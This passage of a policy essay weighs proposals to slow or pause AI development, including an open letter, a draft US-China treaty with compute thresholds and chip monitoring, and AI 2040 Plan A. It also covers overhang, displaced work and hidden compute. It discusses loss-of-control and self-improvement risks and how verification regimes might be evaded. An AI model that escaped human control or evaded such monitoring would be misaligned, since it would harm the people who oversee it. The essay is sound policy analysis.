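| 12 months | 2 times | 54 hours |

If the length of tasks that AI models can complete keeps growing at the current rate, a regulator who starts writing rules for today's models would face a very different kind of system by the time the rules are finished. If task length doubled every twelve months instead, the system would still be recognisable. To get the same result at the current rate, the regulator would have to finish in 3.6 months. New York's RAISE Act will have taken about 19 months from its passage to its start date. In that time, task length would grow almost fortyfold at the current rate, or threefold at a twelve-month doubling time.

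Meadows' advice holds up well here, provided it can be followed. But going from 3.6 to 12 months means cutting the growth rate by 70%. The middle row suggests that even a complete ban on using AI for AI research would fall well short of that, so a slowdown on this scale would also have to limit compute or human research.

The loop's gain could change too. Ten doublings take three years at a steady 3.6 months each. They would take about 23 months if better agents made each doubling 10% shorter than the last, or about 57 months if ideas became harder to find and each doubling took 10% longer. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the data behind this debate are weaker than most people realise and that experiments would help most.

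Task length is also an incomplete measure of what regulators worry about. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in METR's newer tests, models had to design evaluations for METR's own researchers, who found none of the results useful. A rule that depends on a model's good judgement may stay current longer than the table implies.

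### From an open letter to a treaty

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, who started an AI company the same year. The letter called for a verifiable pause but proposed no way to verify it, and no major lab stopped.

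In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22. Existing models would stay in use, but nobody could train a new one on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence built with current methods would probably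 kill everyone.

Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and nobody could keep the equivalent of more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at a third of their rated speed perform about 3.2 × 10^23 operations a year, so an unmonitored owner would need about three years to reach the ban's threshold but less than two weeks to pass the lower threshold for monitoring. This suggests that the 16-chip limit would be much better at enforcing the ban than at enforcing the monitoring.

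*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group that writes detailed scenarios, proposes slowing AI development instead of stopping it for decades. Its scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, both countries would first declare their computing infrastructure and pause all new training, probably by checking that chips only run finished models. In *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), governments then allow rapid growth in the early 2030s and pause again in the mid-2030s, when models match human geniuses. They use the second pause for alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend), then deploy millions of those models.

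| Proposal | What it limits | How anyone would check | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Not specified | At least six months |
| Statement, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | Until scientists and the public agree |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Chip tracking, inspectors, interviews, whistleblowers | Possibly decades |
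| Plan A, 2026 | All new training at first, then progress past agreed levels | Licensed data centres with foreign auditors | About ten years |

Plan A is a slowdown only relative to the pace its writers expect without it. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), project lead Daniel Kokotajlo said he expects the economy to roughly double every year under the plan.

### Chips and ideas that pile up

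The best-known objection to a pause is overhang, the build-up of unused chips and ideas that developers could exploit all at once when it ends. How large the jump would be depends on what the pause leaves running. Suppose that without a pause the compute in the largest training runs would grow fourfold a year, and that algorithms would improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated. After a two-year pause on larger training runs, the backlog would be:

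| What continues during the pause | Backlog of effective compute |
|---|---|
| Chip production and research | 576 times |
| Research only | 36 times |
| Chip production only | 16 times |
| Neither | None |

Developers couldn't use the backlog from a pause immediately, because a large training run takes months. But if a two-year pause delayed later models by only six months, 75% of the pause would be offset. That figure excludes the benefit of giving safety researchers two years to study models that weren't changing.

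An early pause can release a backlog of tests and still help lead to a lasting agreement, as happened with nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped their tests in late 1958. The Soviet Union spent part of the pause preparing bombs, and when it resumed testing in September 1961, it set off more than 50 in little over two months, including the largest ever exploded. Two years later, the same three countries signed a treaty that permanently ended their tests in the air, in space and under water.

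Scher and colleagues address overhang by restricting research as well as training. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a training run of 10^24 operations would match one of today's 10^26 runs within about 2.6 years. The coalition would have to decide which machine-learning papers are too dangerous to write, and it would have to interview researchers to check on their work. Meadows would have placed this close to number 4 on her list of leverage points, since it limits a system's ability to invent new things, and she would have expected strong resistance.

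The AI Futures Project uses the same worry to argue against a full stop, which it calls Plan S. It argues that a full stop would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and that the race would then resume, possibly under worse political conditions. Plan A is meant to use the time for alignment research and let capability rise in steps, so that fewer capability gains remain to be made quickly when the agreement breaks down.

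But Plan A allows chip production to continue. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, criticises it for leaving a pile of "dry tinder", because a side that defected after several years of rapid chip-building could convert a huge stock of data centres to training. A commenter on Forethought's essay asked whether the deal should slow chip production too. Meadows' bathtub analogy suggests that it should, because limiting how people use a stock doesn't stop the stock from growing. But slowing production would be one of the most expensive things to ask of both countries.

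### Work that moves elsewhere

Developers can also move work to whatever a restriction doesn't cover. OpenAI measured this internally in August 2026, when it restricted its Astra model to more secure computers. According to OpenAI's September report, also titled *Research acceleration*, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week, but compute for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the fall.

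These percentages imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the compute, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction's effect on the pace of research was 85% offset, but its purpose was to keep a dangerous model on secure machines, and that effect was not offset. The measurement covers one week at one company, but it is the only direct measurement of an offset among the AI policies discussed so far, and it did not require estimating what would have happened over several years.

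Nuclear testing similarly moved underground after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which still allowed underground tests. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Radioactive fallout dropped sharply, so the treaty succeeded as a health measure, but it did much less to slow the development of weapons.

The same reaction between countries is the standard argument against one country pausing alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, China's leading company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore propose backing a treaty with export controls on chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt projects outside it. They also expect most countries to join willingly after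 the United States and China do, in return for security and access to computing power for permitted uses.

This part of the argument depends on AI continuing to need thousands of specialised chips. Scher and colleagues concede that faster feedback in research, or chips that are easier to make, could make reliable monitoring impossible, and they see this as a reason to start soon. The AI Futures Project has a similar deadline in mind, since it assumes that someone could build enough computing power without being tracked in about ten years.

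### Hidden projects

Some projects would continue in secret. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. Unlike that treaty, which had no inspections, Plan A has many. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a supporter, describes a system of foreign auditors in licensed data centres that would account for 98.5% of China's chips. Technology to check what the chips are doing would take another year or two to develop.

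The missing 1.5% would be about 42,000 hidden H100-equivalents, based on ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million for China. That is enough to train about eight models a year with 10^26 operations each. The draft treaty bans training runs a hundredth of that size, so hiding this much computing power would defeat it.

The same leak is less dangerous under Plan A, because a hidden project with 1.5% of a country's chips would compete against legal ones with about 65 times as much. Under a full stop, it would have no competition and could take its time. The risk of a secret breakthrough would therefore grow with the length of the pause, which is the AI Futures Project's other reason for rejecting Plan S. This is a good argument as long as the legal projects are safer than the hidden one. If they aren't, keeping them ahead would change who causes an accident without making one less likely.

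### Reaching a deal

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as essentially an arms control deal that lets both countries take time over safety without fearing that the other will cut corners. Safety would then be the kind of shared goal that Meadows looked for.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the shared danger is enough to produce an agreement, because countries would still have to settle who keeps the lead, who sets the thresholds and who inspects computers the military uses. Plan A attracts China by giving its companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Scher and colleagues admit their own treaty would give up the American lead, but consider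 this better than a race to superintelligence.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how governments would monitor all the computing but has no procedures for making decisions. Suppose American auditors think a new model is safe to deploy and Chinese auditors don't. Good information about the model won't settle whose judgment prevails. The draft treaty does create an Executive Council, but it starts with two members and could easily deadlock. If a treaty bans large training runs, a deadlock at least leaves the ban in place.

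Plan A assumes that by 2028 American leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of superintelligence, and that private companies will stay in charge of building it. One reader objected that a government convinced of the danger would take over the companies, and that an unconvinced one would have no reason to make a deal with China.

### The race and its rivals

One objection to a treaty to slow AI concerns paradigms, the shared beliefs that Meadows ranks second on her list of leverage points. She cites Jay Forrester's remark that, however a country's tax law is written, what people actually pay ends up close to what society considers fair. If the same holds for AI, people will find ways around a treaty that contradicts what they believe.

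The dominant belief in Washington is that the United States and China are racing to develop advanced AI. It assumes that whoever succeeds first gains a lasting advantage and that the other side won't stop. Under these assumptions, slowing down means losing, so proposals for a pause fail before anyone asks how to verify one. The belief is also partly self-fulfilling, because each country sees the other's efforts as evidence of a race.

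Two rivals to this framing appeared in November 2026. In one, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI could be near a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

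In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think that slow adaptation by people and organisations will set the pace. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo. They take automated AI research seriously but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence.

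| View | Main danger | What to do | Slowing development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | The rival country gets ahead | Build faster and restrict the rival | A mistake |
| Superintelligence, as in the draft treaty | Losing control of AI for good | Stop until it is safe | The central measure |
| Manchester Compact | AI that improves without human direction | Agree on oversight, disclosure and checks | Not among the four topics |
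| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | Institutions that can't cope | Reform them and make society more resilient | Not the priority |

In Meadows' terms, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would strengthen balancing loops (number 8), which they think people have neglected most. Her preference for slowing growth doesn't refute them, because they think the growth that matters is in adoption. If the harm comes from how fast hospitals, banks and armies adopt AI, human caution already keeps that loop's gain low, but if it comes from agents improving agents inside a few companies, slow adoption outside gives no protection. The measurements at OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore more relevant to this disagreement than any argument about paradigms. So far they support a real speed-up in research but not yet a loop that runs without people.

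The Manchester Compact relies on modest measures. Principles agreed at a summit are what Meadows called informal agreements, the weakest kind of rule, and disclosure is an information flow. Its framing is more ambitious, since it is meant to get rivals to treat loss of control as a shared problem.

### Signs of a change of view

Official views on AI can reverse quickly, as they have in Britain. In November 2023 Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. In February 2025 Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit. Burnham's speech came less than two years later, so it could mark a lasting change or another short-lived one.

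The public has been more consistent. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Voters' rejection of data centres in 2026 is consistent with this, though their reasons are less clear. But poll respondents don't have to give anything up, and supporting rules is a weaker commitment than supporting a treaty that lets China catch up.

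Opinion has also moved inside the industry. In an earlier post, *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI treated slowing the whole field as a question safety research might help answer. In September 2026 the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. He argued that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

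Meadows would have checked this against what OpenAI did. It had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. Its staff spent 77% more working time on safety and alignment in September than in January, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in. In October the median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, was 62% higher than in September.
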